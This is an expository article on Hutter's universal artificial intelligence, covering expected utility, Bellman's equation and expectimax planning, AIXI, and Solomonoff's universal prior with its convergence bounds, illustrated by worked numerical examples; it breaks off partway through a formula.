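# Expected utility, universal induction and the Bellman equation: the theory of an agent that decides in an unknown world

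## What does it mean to build decision theory from probability, utility and induction?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent should choose its actions in a world it does not know in advance. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by joining two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how to choose well over many steps when the agent knows the probability of everything that might happen. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting data when nobody knows the probabilities. The combined theory defines an agent called AIXI by a formula for the best action, which no computer can evaluate exactly. AIXI serves as an ideal, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

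In the lecture slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter describes decision theory as probability plus utility theory, and universal induction as Ockham plus Bayes plus Turing. Hutter calls the combination of the two a unified view of artificial intelligence.

Each name stands for an idea. Ockham's is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising one's confidence in each hypothesis as data come in. Turing's universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is used to define a hypothesis as a program and a simpler hypothesis as a shorter program. Later in the same slides, Hutter replaces Turing with Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations. All four belong, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a longer list that adds Solomonoff, Kolmogorov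 and Bellman. The plus signs only show which ideas go in, and most of the theory is working out how those ideas fit together.

### Choosing once

Probability and utility meet in the notion of expected utility. The usual illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to lug around is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$, multiplied by the probability of that outcome if one performs $A$, and summed:

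$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take it. Leaving it would be better only if the probability of rain were below one half.

The advice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between these utilities as well as on their order. Suppose the walker values the same three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8. The order of preference has not changed, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The advice changes because carrying the umbrella, which was halfway between the worst outcome and the best under the original numbers, is now only a third of the way up. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, keeps the gaps in proportion and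 so never changes the advice.

It is not obvious why anyone should maximise expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a famous answer in 1944. They proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities) satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage did without the stated probabilities. He proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy a different set of axioms, they determine a single probability function as well as a utility function. In both theorems the utility function is unique except for the changes of scale described above.

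Two of the requirements are completeness (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them).

Philosophers dispute the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Savage's proof also requires, for any outcome, an act that yields that outcome in every state of the world. This includes acts that nobody could perform, such as one that would bring everyone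 total bliss even where a meteor has wiped out humanity. A further objection is that a person whose preferences fit the formula may not really have the probabilities and utilities that the formula assigns. This objection has less force against Hutter's construction, which defines the agent as maximising expected utility instead of inferring a utility function from its behaviour.

### Two gaps, and what fills them

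The walker had two advantages that most agents lack. The matter ended with a single choice, and somebody had supplied the figure 0.6.

Repeating a decision does not by itself require planning ahead. In a variant from Hutter's slides, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses every day. The umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while the sunglasses bring a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The best plan is to minimise each day's expected loss by taking the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds one in eight, because carrying an umbrella does not change tomorrow's weather.

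A chess move changes what comes next. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 report that founded the theory, Hutter imagines an agent that plays one game after another, makes one move per step, and receives a reward of 1 only when it wins. If it looked no further than the next reward, it would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Hutter expects that such an agent would still play very badly with finer rewards, say for the number of pieces on the board. The agent has to judge a move by everything that may follow from it, and the formula for a single choice contains no method for working that out.

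The other gap is that decision theory does not supply the probabilities. Hutter lists several answers that someone might defend for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. One is 1, because the sun has risen every day so far. Another is $(d+1)/(d+2)$ after $d$ sunrises, a rule due to Laplace. A third is 1 minus the proportion of stars that explode per day. All three make sunrise very likely, but they rest on different assumptions, and when the outcome is less certain such differences could change a decision. Savage's theorem does not help to choose among them, because it recovers whatever probabilities a person's preferences already imply, sensible or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that normative decision theory is a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside the question of which beliefs are reasonable. Bayes' rule does not supply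 the initial probabilities either, because it only turns old probabilities into new ones.

Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) extended the theory to sequences of choices. Bellman's equation defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows, so each choice depends on its long-run consequences. The equation requires the probabilities to be known. Solomonoff, in papers of 1964 and 1978, proposed a way to assign them using a universal prior, a starting distribution over all computable hypotheses that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a closely related measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Solomonoff's theory, though, describes an observer who predicts a sequence without influencing it.

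Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) describes decision theory as suited to active agents in known environments, and universal induction as suited to passive prediction in unknown ones. Neither theory covers active agents in unknown environments.

| | Probabilities known | Probabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choices do not affect what comes next | Expected utility, one choice at a time | Solomonoff's universal induction |
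| Choices affect what comes next | Sequential decision theory, with Bellman's equation | AIXI |

Hutter's main idea for the last cell, given in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), is to replace the unknown distribution in the Bellman equations with a suitably generalised version of Solomonoff's. Hutter had already noted in the 2000 report that the combined agent does not reduce exactly to Solomonoff's predictor when its only task is to predict a sequence, and that it was hard to prove rigorously in what sense the agent is optimal.

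The literature on the agent grew from that report, in which Hutter still called it AIξ and its rewards "credits". Hutter's paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* followed in December 2000. The 2003 introduction uses the name AIXI, and the 2005 book contains the fuller mathematical treatment. Hutter and colleagues present their 2024 textbook as both a prequel to that book, because it teaches the prerequisites more gently, and a sequel, because it covers the progress of the following twenty years.

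### The cycle of agent and environment

Stating this exactly requires a common description of chess, weather and everything else an agent might face. Hutter describes them all as a series of cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent performs an **action** $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a **percept** $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical **reward** $r_k$. This repeats until the last cycle, $m$. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, they might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

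The **history** $h$ is the full record of actions and percepts so far; before cycle $k$ it is $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$. A **policy** $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An **environment** is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept after every history and action. For the true environment, $\mu$, this probability is $\mu(e_k \mid h a_k)$. A percept may depend on anything in the past, but not on future actions.

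The walker's decision fits this scheme. Each morning is a cycle, with "take" and "leave" as the actions, the weather as the observation and the original utilities as the rewards. One possible history of two mornings is (take, rain, 5), (leave, dry, 10), with a total reward of 15. If rain has probability 0.6 every morning regardless of the past, the probability of those percepts, for those actions, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But if a flatmate borrows any umbrella left at home, tomorrow's chance of staying dry depends on today's action, so the rule $\mu$ must take the whole history as its input. With four combinations of action and weather per morning, even this toy world has about $10^{18}$ possible histories of a thirty-day month.

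Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape. This setup is almost symmetrical until reward is added. Hutter includes reward because, in his view, humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

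An environment is computable, informally, if some program can take the agent's actions and print the percepts that the environment would have returned. An arcade game is computable in this sense, and so is a chess opponent that runs on a laptop. If chance plays a part, the program only has to calculate the probability of each percept to any desired accuracy. Speed does not matter, so a program that needs a billion years per percept still counts. The definition excludes, for instance, an environment that correctly reports, for every computer program in turn, whether that program will ever stop, because Turing proved that no single program can do this.

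The only restriction Hutter places on the unknown world is that it must be computable. Solomonoff's prior depends on this restriction because it assigns weights according to the lengths of programs. Whether the actual world is computable is a question for physics, and Hutter holds that modern physics provides strong evidence that it is, at least in the relevant respects. The mathematical results hold either way, but their relevance to real agents depends on the answer.

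With this vocabulary the formula for the umbrella carries over to a whole lifetime. The policy takes the place of the act, the complete history takes the place of the outcome, and the sum of the rewards takes the place of the utility. The **value** of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \sum_{h} P(h)\,(r_1 + r_2 + \ldots + r_m)$$

where the sum runs over all complete histories of $m$ cycles, and $P(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ when $\pi$ chooses the actions and $\mu$ returns the percepts. For two mornings of independent weather, always taking the umbrella has value 10 and always leaving it has value 8. A policy can also react to what happens. Taking the umbrella on the first morning, and leaving it on the second only if the first was dry, has value 5 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 9.6.

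If the agent knows $\mu$, and there are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, then in principle it could list every deterministic policy, compute the value of each and pick the one with the highest value. Hutter writes that in the simplest case, where the known environment is also deterministic, the unrealistic assumption of complete knowledge "has trivialized everything".

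## How does the Bellman equation find the best plan when the environment is known?

Listing every policy is feasible for two or three cycles but soon becomes infeasible. Suppose an agent has two actions and its environment has two possible percepts per cycle. A deterministic policy has to fix an action for the first cycle, an action for the second cycle after each of the two percepts, an action for the third after each of the four pairs of percepts, and so on. Two cycles require three decisions, so there are $2^3 = 8$ policies. Three cycles require seven decisions, so there are 128 policies. The thirty mornings of the walker's month require about a billion decisions, and the number of policies has more than 300 million digits.

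Richard Bellman met the same difficulty in problems such as running production lines and choosing long-term investments. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) wrote that computing the return of every policy is often impractical, and "virtually impossible" where chance affects the outcome. He argued that this method requires more information than anyone needs. A person who has a rule for choosing well in whatever situation arises can decide today without settling what to do next week. The rule only has to use what has happened so far. Bellman's earlier report for the research institute RAND, *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, defines the subject as processes in which the outcomes of earlier operations may guide later ones.

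### The principle of optimality

Bellman derived every equation in the theory from one observation, the **principle of optimality**. Whatever the first decision is, and whatever situation it leads to, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for that situation.

A policy with the highest possible value must choose as well as possible after every history it can reach. If it chose badly after one such history $h$, replacing only its choices after $h$ with better ones would raise the expected total reward by the improvement multiplied by the probability of reaching $h$, so the original policy would not have had the highest value.

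If the probability of reaching $h$ is zero, the repair gains nothing, and a policy can take any action there without losing value. As Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the principle also does not hold for policies that are only nearly optimal. A policy that loses 0.5 of expected reward after a percept of probability 0.01 is only 0.005 short of the best value at the start, but 0.5 short once that percept has arrived.

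### Working backwards from the last cycle

To turn the principle into a calculation, let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest expected sum of future rewards that any policy can obtain from history $h$ onward in the environment $\mu$. After the last cycle there is nothing left to collect, so

$$V^*_\mu(h) = 0 \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ of } m \text{ complete cycles.}$$

Now go back to some earlier history $h$ and suppose that the agent takes action $a$. The environment returns percept $e$ with probability $\mu(e \mid ha)$. This percept includes a reward $r$, and it extends the history to $hae$, from which the agent can expect at most $V^*_\mu(hae)$. The value of the action is therefore

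$$V^*_\mu(ha) = \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r + V^*_\mu(hae)\,\bigr]$$

The agent chooses its action but not the percept that follows. The value of the history is thus the value of the best action available there:

$$V^*_\mu(h) = \max_a V^*_\mu(ha)$$

Together these two lines are the Bellman equation over histories. Although $V^*_\mu$ appears on both sides, the equation is not circular, because the value of a history depends only on the values of histories one cycle longer. Those depend on longer ones still, until the last cycle, where the value is zero. The calculation starts there and works back to the present. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, state the equation in the same two parts, for rewards that count less the later they come, but their agent learns to predict the values of its actions directly instead of planning.

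The **informed agent**, which Hutter calls AIμ, always takes an action with the highest $V^*_\mu(ha)$. It knows the true probabilities but not which percept will come. By Hutter's definition of the agent, no other policy has a higher expected reward. If two actions tie for the highest value, either is optimal, and Hutter picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.

To keep the definition sound, Hutter assumes finitely many actions, so that a best one exists, and finitely many percepts with bounded rewards, so that the averages exist. A finite $m$ gives the calculation a last cycle to start from, though how large $m$ should be is a separate question.

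### An investment over two cycles

Suppose an agent lives for two cycles and has two actions at the start. "Take" gives a reward of 0.5 at once and 0.2 in the next cycle, whatever the agent then does. "Invest" gives no immediate reward but produces a signal, which is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. After investing, the agent can go left or right. Left gives a reward of 1 if the signal was good and 0 if it was bad. Right gives 0.3 either way.

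The calculation starts with the second cycle. After a good signal, left is worth 1 and right 0.3, so the value of that history is 1. After a bad signal, left is worth 0 and right 0.3, so the value is 0.3. Going back one cycle,

$$V^*_\mu(\text{invest}) = 0.8 \times (0 + 1) + 0.2 \times (0 + 0.3) = 0.86$$

$$V^*_\mu(\text{take}) = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$$

The informed agent invests. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would compare an immediate 0.5 with an immediate 0, and take.

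Investing is worth 0.86 because the agent can see the signal before it chooses between left and right. If it had to fix its second action in advance, investing would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 with left and 0.3 with right, so at most 0.8. The agent would lose 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 because a bad signal has probability 0.2, and going right after one is worth 0.3. In the formula, fixing the second action in advance moves the maximum over second actions from inside the average over signals to outside it.

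With these numbers the agent should invest either way, but that depends on the probability of a good signal, $p$. An agent that can react should invest if $p + 0.3(1-p)$ exceeds 0.7, which happens when $p$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that calculated as if it had to commit in advance would invest only if $p$ exceeded 0.7. If $p$ is between 4/7 and 0.7, an agent that can react but puts the maximum in the wrong place will choose the wrong first action.

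A maximum can also be placed too far inside the formula. If the maximum over the first action were inside the average over signals, the agent would choose as if it already knew which signal investing would bring. It would invest and go left if the signal was going to be good, and take if it was going to be bad, for an expected total of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. This is too high, because the actual agent has to make its first choice without the signal. Maxima and averages must therefore follow the order in which the actions and percepts occur.

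Substituting the Bellman equation into itself, cycle after cycle, makes that order visible. In cycle $k$, after history $h$, the informed agent's action is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \mu(e_k \ldots e_m \mid h,\, a_k \ldots a_m)$$

The symbol $\arg\max$ stands for the action that achieves the maximum. The last factor is the probability that the environment returns the percepts $e_k$ to $e_m$ if the agent performs the actions $a_k$ to $a_m$. It is the product of the probabilities for the single cycles. This alternation of maximum and expectation is known as **expectimax**. It can be drawn as a tree that branches at each cycle, first into the agent's possible actions and then into the percepts that may follow each action. Expectimax is related to minimax, which chess programs use to look ahead, assuming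 that the opponent will always make the strongest reply. Hutter notes in the 2000 report that if the environment is such an opponent, the informed agent plays the minimax strategy.

### The best policy and the best next step

Although the recursion chooses one action at a time, Hutter proved that an agent that works this way behaves like one that compares whole policies and adopts the best.

The proof starts from a different description of the environment. In place of a probability for each percept, Hutter considers a set of deterministic environments, each of which responds to any given actions in one fixed way, and gives each of them a probability. The two descriptions match if the probability of a sequence of percepts equals the total probability of the deterministic environments that would produce it. In the investment example, two such environments are enough. One, with probability 0.8,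 always shows the good signal to an agent that invests, and the other, with probability 0.2, always shows the bad one. Every policy then earns a definite total in each environment:

| Policy | Total if the signal is good | Total if the signal is bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Invest, then left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Invest, then right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Invest, then left if good, right if bad | 1 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
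| Invest, then right if good, left if bad | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |

The best policy has the value that the recursion gave, and it prescribes the same actions. Hutter's theorem is that, in general, an agent that picks the best whole policy consistent with its history in every cycle takes the same actions as one that follows the recursion.

The main step of the proof concerns the point at which a policy reacts to a percept. A policy for the second cycle is a function $f$ that assigns an action $f(e)$ to each percept $e$. Let $g(e,a)$ be the contribution to the expected total from percept $e$ followed by action $a$. Then

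$$\max_f \sum_e g(e, f(e)) = \sum_e \max_a g(e, a)$$

On the left, the agent chooses a complete function before summing over the percepts, while on the right it chooses a separate action for each percept. The two sides are equal because each term of the sum involves only the action for its own percept, so the best function is the one that gives the best action for each percept. In the example, the best function assigns left to the good signal and right to the bad one, and both sides equal 0.8 + 0.06. In the 2000 report, Hutter proves this for an agent with two cycles left and remarks that the general case differs only in its messier notation.

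The theorem lets the agent plan the walker's month by working through the roughly $10^{18}$ possible histories, which takes far less computation than comparing every policy. It also means that the calculation is the same whatever the source of the uncertainty. The figure of 0.8 may describe real chance in the environment, the agent's incomplete information about a deterministic environment, or a combination of the two.

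### Goals for which the principle fails

The argument that one can repair a bad part of a plan works because the agent maximises an expected sum. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, set out what the Bellman equation requires more generally. The probabilities of what comes next must depend on the past only through a summary that the agent can update step by step. The complete history is always such a summary. The total return must split into a contribution from the next step and a return from the rest. The method that reduces uncertain returns to a single number must respect both of these structures. In particular, applying it in stages must give the same number as applying it all at once. Expected sums of rewards meet all these conditions.

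Some cautious goals do not. For example, an agent might judge each plan by the average of the worst half of its outcomes, a form of conditional value at risk. Suppose this agent receives 2 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a certain 3 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2.

Once the coin has landed tails, the gamble is better than the certain 3 by this criterion, because its worst half, a 0.2 chance of 1 and 0.3 of the chance of 10, averages 6.4. Before the toss, planning to take the 3 is better. The worst half of that plan's outcomes is heads, which averages 2. If the agent plans to gamble, a 0.1 chance of receiving 1 enters the worst half and lowers the average to 1.8. The best plan is therefore to refuse the gamble after tails. An agent that worked backwards would accept it, and so would choose a plan that is worse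 by its own standard at the start.

Rosas and colleagues find that criteria of this kind generally fail the requirement about summing up in stages, but that reweighting the probabilities can often restore a recursion. A criterion that averages exponentials of the return can penalise risk and still satisfy a Bellman equation. Hutter's agent maximises an expected sum, so its recursion holds.

### When states recur

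Most of the literature on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, applies the Bellman equation to a simpler kind of environment called a **Markov decision process**. In this environment, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the action the agent has just taken. The latest observation therefore serves as the state $s$ of the environment, and the agent can base its decisions on that alone.

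If there is no last cycle, the usual way to keep the sum of rewards finite is to multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every cycle of delay. The textbook form of the equation, which Rosas and colleagues derive as a special case of theirs, is

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \Bigr]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. This time the equation really is circular, because the agent may return to $s$, so the value of a state can depend on itself. The solution is a fixed point, a set of values that the right-hand side leaves unchanged.

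Consider a fishing pond that is either low or full. Fishing in a low pond pays 1 and leaves it low. Waiting pays 0 and lets it fill up. Fishing in a full pond pays 4.5 and leaves it low, and for simplicity that is the only action when the pond is full. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the equations are

$$V^*(\text{low}) = \max\bigl[\,1 + 0.5\,V^*(\text{low}),\; 0.5\,V^*(\text{full})\,\bigr], \qquad V^*(\text{full}) = 4.5 + 0.5\,V^*(\text{low})$$

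Bellman proposed solving such equations by successive approximation: guess the values, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. If both guesses are 0, the values for the low and the full pond develop like this:

| Round | Low | Full | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.625 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.8125 | 5.75 | 0.25 |

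The exact values are 3 and 6, and the best policy is to wait when the pond is low and fish when it is full. Each round cuts the larger of the two errors at least in half, because the old values are multiplied by 0.5 in the equation. Bellman noted that one can also begin with a guess at the policy, such as always fishing, which has values of 2 and 5.5. If the approximation starts from the values of a policy, the values never fall from one round to the next.

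The work per round depends on the number of states, not on how long the fisher intends to live. Planning by state saves work even if the process never revisits a state, because different histories can lead to the same one. In another of Bellman's examples, somebody owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single mining machine. Each use of the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left in that mine or permanently wrecks the machine. The state is the amount of gold in each mine. After one successful use in each, the amounts are the same whichever mine came first, so a single calculation covers both histories.

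This problem also has a short solution, which is to use the machine in the mine where the expected gain from the next use, divided by the chance of wrecking the machine, is larger. Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms of gold. In Anaconda the machine survives with probability 0.5 and extracts 60 per cent of the gold, and in Bonanza it survives with probability 0.8 and extracts 30 per cent. The next use yields 30 kilograms on average in Anaconda and 24 in Bonanza, but the owner should begin with Bonanza. Two uses in that order yield 24 + 0.8 × 30 = 48 kilograms on average, against 30 + 0.5 × 24 = 42 in the other order. Bellman warned that such a simple rule does not hold for more complicated processes, and cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro.

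### When nothing recurs

In Hutter's theory, a percept may depend on anything in the past, so no state short of the complete history is certain to contain everything relevant.

One can still write the problem in the textbook form by treating each history as a state, as Hutter does in the 2000 report. He sets the probability of moving from one history to another to zero unless the new one extends the old one by a single cycle. The textbook equation then becomes the recursion over histories, which does not require the Markov property. It also allows the environment's rules to change over time and parts of the environment to remain hidden from the agent.

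In this general setting, no state ever occurs twice, because every cycle makes the history longer. As Hutter writes, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" The agent can't reuse a value computed for one history in another unless it knows something further about the environment. Someone who knows that the pond is either low or full can treat thousands of histories as equivalent. Hutter sees no obvious measure of similarity between histories that would work in every environment, so a universal agent cannot merge them in advance. The equation still defines the best action, but it no longer reduces the work of finding it.

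For this reason, among others, Hutter describes the unfolded expectimax formula as "more natural and useful here" than a "pseudo-recursive" Bellman equation. When the environment is known, the choice affects only presentation, since both forms lead to the same actions. It matters more for AIXI, whose candidate environments may assign probabilities that sum to less than one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that an agent that follows the unfolded formula may then fail to maximise expected reward, and that the recursive definition also leads to a better result about how close the agent is to being computable. Leike's thesis also takes the recursive form as standard.

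In some environments, planning takes less computation even with complete histories. Suppose the agent's life divides into independent episodes, such as a series of separate games, so that nothing it does in one game affects the next. The later games then add the same amount to the value of every current action. They do not affect which action is best, so the agent only has to plan to the end of the current game. The walker's mornings with independent weather are the extreme case, in which every episode lasts one cycle.

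In general, though, the agent has to work through the whole tree. Each further cycle multiplies its size by the number of possible combinations of action and percept. With four combinations per cycle, a computer that examined a billion complete histories per second would need about 18 minutes for a life of 20 cycles, 37 years for 30 cycles and 38 million years for 40. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, call the computing time "unacceptable for all but tiny values of m", and they estimate the values by sampling possible futures instead.

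The agent that Hutter has in mind would have far more than four combinations, since it might receive video images and produce images in return. As rough magnitudes, Hutter suggests a life of $2^{32}$ cycles, or about four billion, and $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept in each. Such an agent could experience only a tiny fraction of the possible percepts. Its complete tree would have $2^{2^{48}}$ branches, a number with about 85 trillion digits.

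## Where do the probabilities come from when the environment is unknown?

The informed agent takes its probabilities from $\mu$. An agent that does not know $\mu$ can start with several candidate environments, give each a weight, and shift weight towards the candidates whose predictions come true. The method is easiest to follow without actions, where a predictor watches a sequence of bits it cannot influence and states a probability for the next bit. A candidate environment $\nu$ is then a rule that gives, for every finite string $x$, the probability $\nu(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$.

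### A mixture of three hypotheses

Suppose the predictor considers three hypotheses. "Always 1" has a prior weight of 1/2, "alternating, starting with 1" has 1/4, and "fair coin" has 1/4. The **Bayesian mixture** $\xi$ is the weighted average of their probabilities:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

The probability that the sequence begins with a 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8. When the bits arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to those bits, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

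| Bits so far | Always 1 | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1, 1 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 33/34 |

After three 1s, "always 1" still has weight 1/2, while "fair coin" has weight 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. The first weight is 16 times the second, so the posterior weight of "always 1" is 16/17. The next bit is a 1 with probability 16/17 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34.

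After the first 1, the probability that the next bit is 1 falls from 7/8 to 9/14, even though a 1 was expected, because the alternating hypothesis also predicted that 1 and now predicts a 0. The predictor doesn't have to decide which hypothesis is true, because it always uses the weighted average of their predictions.

If the first bit is a 0, only "fair coin" keeps any weight in this mixture. The predictor then gives every later bit a probability of one half, even if it sees nothing but 0s, because "always 0" was not among its hypotheses and evidence cannot raise a weight of zero.

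### Every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff's remedy was to include every hypothesis that a program can compute. There are infinitely many of these, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the sum infinite. Solomonoff's rule instead bases the weights on the lengths of programs.

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string $x$ is the length $\ell(p)$, in bits, of the shortest program $p$ that makes a fixed universal machine $U$ print $x$ and stop:

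$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A short program can print a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The complexity $K(\nu)$ of a hypothesis $\nu$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. It can be small even when the data are complex. For example, "the coin is fair" is a very simple hypothesis, although most of the sequences that a fair coin produces are complex.

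The **universal prior** gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so ten extra bits of program reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The weights sum to at most 1 if every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The mixture is then

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Solomonoff's other definition does not mention hypotheses. Imagine filling the machine's program tape by tossing a fair coin. The tape begins with a particular program $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The universal prior of $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

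$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that the output may continue after $x$. The definition requires $U$ to be a machine that never erases what it has printed. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only minimal programs, which print $x$ but have no shorter beginning that also prints it.

Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Although the second contains only deterministic programs, mixtures of these programs already represent hypotheses about chance. For example, suppose that some 20-bit instruction tells the machine to copy the rest of its tape to the output. If every bit on the tape is random, the tape begins with this instruction followed by a given string of $n$ bits with probability $2^{-20} \times 2^{-n}$. The first factor is the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis,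 and the second is the probability that a fair coin gives to the string.

These formulas combine the four ideas behind universal induction. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the prior as a compromise between Occam and Epicurus. Every hypothesis has a positive weight, as Epicurus's principle requires, and the weight shrinks with the length of the program, in keeping with Occam's razor. Bayes' rule removes the hypotheses that the data contradict and reweights the others. Turing's universal machine supplies the list of hypotheses and the language in which their lengths are measured.

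### Why the predictions converge

The main results about prediction rest on one simple property, **dominance**. A sum of terms that are never negative is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

In the small example, the mixture's probability for an unbroken run of 1s never falls below 1/2, however long the run.

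Now let $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ be an infinite sequence that some program prints, such as the binary digits of π, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest such program. Write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before $x_t$. The predictor's probability for the bit that actually comes next is $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \xi(x_1\ldots x_t)/\xi(x_1\ldots x_{t-1})$. Multiplying these probabilities for the first $n$ bits gives $\xi(x_1 \ldots x_n)$, and by dominance this product never falls below $2^{-K}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

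$$-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \ln \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \le K \ln 2$$

For any $a$ between 0 and 1, $(1-a)^2 \le -\tfrac12 \ln a$. Applying this to every term gives the bound that Hutter derives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le \tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K$$

A sum of infinitely many squared errors can be finite only if the errors shrink to zero, so the predictor becomes nearly certain of each next bit. In the small example, "always 1" has weight $2^{-1}$, which corresponds to a complexity of one bit. The bound is about 0.35, and the squared errors on a sequence of 1s sum to about 0.15.

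The same argument limits the number of serious mistakes. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half. Since the product never falls below $2^{-K}$, this can happen at most $K$ times. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

Many sequences involve chance, and then the best that a predictor can do is to give the right probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the bits, then

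$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

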